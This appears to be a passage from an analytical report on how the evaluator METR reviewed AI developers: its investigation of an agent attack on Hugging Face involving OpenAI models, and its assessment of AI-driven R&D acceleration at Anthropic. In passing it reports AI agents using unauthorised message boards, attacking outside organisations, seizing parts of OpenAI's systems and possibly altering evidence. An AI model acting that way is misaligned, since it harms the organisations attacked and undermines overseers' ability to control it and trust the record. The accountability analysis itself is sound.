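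METR was open about the weaknesses of its investigation:

- The researchers could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack.
- They could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts themselves, so AI agents did much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also used the message board during the test. METR caught several of their errors and expected that there were more.
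- OpenAI's own systems may have held altered evidence. Agents had gained control of parts of them by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information, and it limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to the company had more than 100. OpenAI's comments also led to changes in the published report's emphasis and tone.

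METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. The report's narrow scope was a bigger problem. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. They also excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

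METR had wanted a broader investigation. According to The Decoder, its July proposal included tracing bad behaviour to its root causes in training and asking whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

By Bovens's measure, the information was unusually good and the questioning worked, because the researchers' requests produced better evidence. The judgement was weak where it mattered most for accountability, because METR judged the agents in detail but had agreed not to judge much of what OpenAI had done to prevent the attack or respond to it.

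It is harder to say how much the investigation added to OpenAI's own account. OpenAI used METR's work in writing its report, so agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. METR's main contribution was to have people from outside the company read the transcripts and explain what they found under their own names.

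### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more time at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any speedup came from using AI to do the work. The employees who signed July's open letter had worried about this possibility.

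METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held around 15 interviews. Its work came to nearly 140 working days, compared with 18 for the three researchers at OpenAI. METR also saw internal data on training, computing power and the test results of unreleased models.

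Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measure, an index that combines models' scores on many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reported that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The index may also exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

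METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the rate of progress has doubled and AI explains 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

Employees using Anthropic's best internal model gave a much more dramatic picture, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reported that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. A review that only repeated the staff's answers would have been far more alarming and probably wrong.

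#### The missing evidence

METR warns at the start of its report that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that the redactions mattered. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing a secret.

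Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of its safety work, admitted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would worsen the risks that worried METR.

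This is a better reason for secrecy than most, since a method for speeding up AI development would be dangerous as well as valuable. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and McCandlish said openly that the information was commercially sensitive. Readers cannot tell how many of the redactions safety alone would justify.

METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed somewhat, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A second evaluator's reading would therefore be especially useful.

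The redaction right was broader than the one Anthropic described in October, when it said it could require only narrowly defined redactions from METR. McCandlish said this project had begun well before the company's embedded evaluations and was separate from them. The November report therefore doesn't fairly test the October promise, but it shows how much a developer may remove when its right covers everything non-public.

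#### Two versions of a risk report

The clearest benefit of METR's access came from comparing two versions of a report on the risks of Anthropic's models. Anthropic published one in August and gave METR a longer, private one. Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that its research had sped up a good deal thanks to AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

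METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public report "overall understates" what was happening. Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" was not false, but it would lead most readers to imagine a figure well below 1.97, and nobody outside the company could have corrected that impression from public documents.

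METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

METR had publicly disagreed with Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that the same kind of section in an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and objected in particular to a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions. Two critical reviews in six months are reasonable evidence that METR's access had not silenced it.

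METR's headline figure was less surprising than the news coverage suggested. Anthropic had already reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi wondered why so many people were surprised, including METR's own staff, who had not expected much acceleration. Their surprise is mildly reassuring about the review, because it suggests that the researchers did not simply find what they were looking for.

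### What the reviews caused

Companies changed several practices after the summer's incidents, but the evaluators who were on site at the time may not have caused those changes. A developer whose models have just attacked another company has many other reasons to act, including lawsuits, bad press and alarm among its own staff.

An invented example shows how little a review might add. Suppose developers pause some of their training after 80% of serious incidents without outside review, and after 90% with it. Out of 100 reviewed incidents, 90 lead to a pause, but 80 would have done so anyway. The review made the difference in only 10 of the 90 pauses, or about 11%, assuming a review never prevents a pause.

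The dates rule out some claims about METR's influence on OpenAI. OpenAI deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face attack before METR's researchers could test it, so the researchers did not cause the deactivation. On 18 August, according to Axios, OpenAI said that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. METR's report came out eight days later, too late to have prompted the pause, but the researchers had given OpenAI two private reports by then, and these might have had some influence.

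Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, after its own models had broken into three organisations. METR's Hugging Face investigation did not cover Anthropic, so developers can evidently respond to an incident without such a review. Anthropic later delayed training its newest model, and the delay became public around the time of Amodei's 30 November essay. This delay is harder to explain, because it followed METR's report by less than four weeks, but Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September.

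The review's effect on evidence is much easier to trace. OpenAI assembled the larger set of transcripts because the researchers had said the smaller one was incomplete, and it used their findings in its own report. At Anthropic, METR's access revealed the difference between the two versions of the August report. McCandlish responded to the November report by promising that the company would publish its own analysis of its progress, along with new safety measures. Anthropic may have planned some of this already, but METR's report at least gave it a reason to promise it publicly.

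#### Regulators, courts and investors

Authorities could impose consequences that evaluators cannot. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that this probe began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so METR's investigation did not prompt it. METR's findings may still help the commission's staff decide which records to demand.

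California sued OpenAI in November. A court can order a company to hand over documents, make its executives testify under oath and require it to change its behaviour. Evaluators deserve credit for the suit only to the extent that the state relied on their findings, and filing after METR's August report does not show that it did. The same applies to the earlier suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, because the attack itself gave that group a reason to sue.

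If regulators and lawyers do start to use evaluators' reports, voluntary reviews could become harder to arrange, because a developer that expects the findings to appear in court has a good reason not to invite evaluators. This would add to the worry that METR already admitted in August. A legal duty to allow investigations would remove this problem, since developers could not avoid the evidence by declining a review.

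Investors may also put pressure on developers, though perhaps not in the direction watchdogs want. KSL reported that Anthropic was planning what could be the largest share offering ever for later in November. People worried about safety would read METR's estimate as a warning, but investors might take it as a sign that the company is improving its product twice as fast as before.

### Reviews with and without access

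The table applies Bovens's four elements to the three reviews.

| | Study of the 2023 commitments | Hugging Face investigation | METR's November assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information** | What 16 companies had published | Internal messages and transcripts from one incident | Internal data and a private risk report from one company |
| **Questioning** | None | Nine OpenAI researchers; requests for more data | About 15 interviews with Anthropic staff |
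| **Judgement** | A score for every company on every indicator | Detailed on the agents, but not on OpenAI's safeguards | Clear on the rate of progress, with most of the key evidence missing |
| **Consequences** | Embarrassment | Embarrassment | Embarrassment |

With access, METR got better information and could ask questions, but only about one company at a time. Wang and colleagues could compare 16 companies, none of which could punish them by withdrawing an invitation. They also published the reasons and references behind all 480 scores, so readers can check any score they dispute. METR had seen far better evidence, but readers of its November report must take much more on trust.

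The two kinds of review can make up for each other's weaknesses. A scorecard like Wang and colleagues' depends on what companies say about themselves. It might reasonably have given Anthropic a point for disclosing in August how much AI was speeding up its research. An evaluator with access could then report, as METR did, that the disclosure was misleadingly modest. Outsiders could in turn show evaluators which claims to check, starting with those the public relies on most.

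Consequences remain the weakest of the four elements. Bad publicity may lead a company to change its behaviour, but in each of these reviews the company decided whether to do so. More access would not fix this, because METR would have had no power to stop a training run at OpenAI even if it had read every file there.

A firmer consequence might come from Anthropic's own safety policy. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra read the November report as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra worked on the Hugging Face investigation but described the Anthropic study as her colleagues' work. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own view of where it stood. METR can disagree with that view, but Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold and what to do next. Anthropic could instead agree in advance that an evaluator's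 finding would trigger specific safeguards, or a pause, until the company had responded to it.
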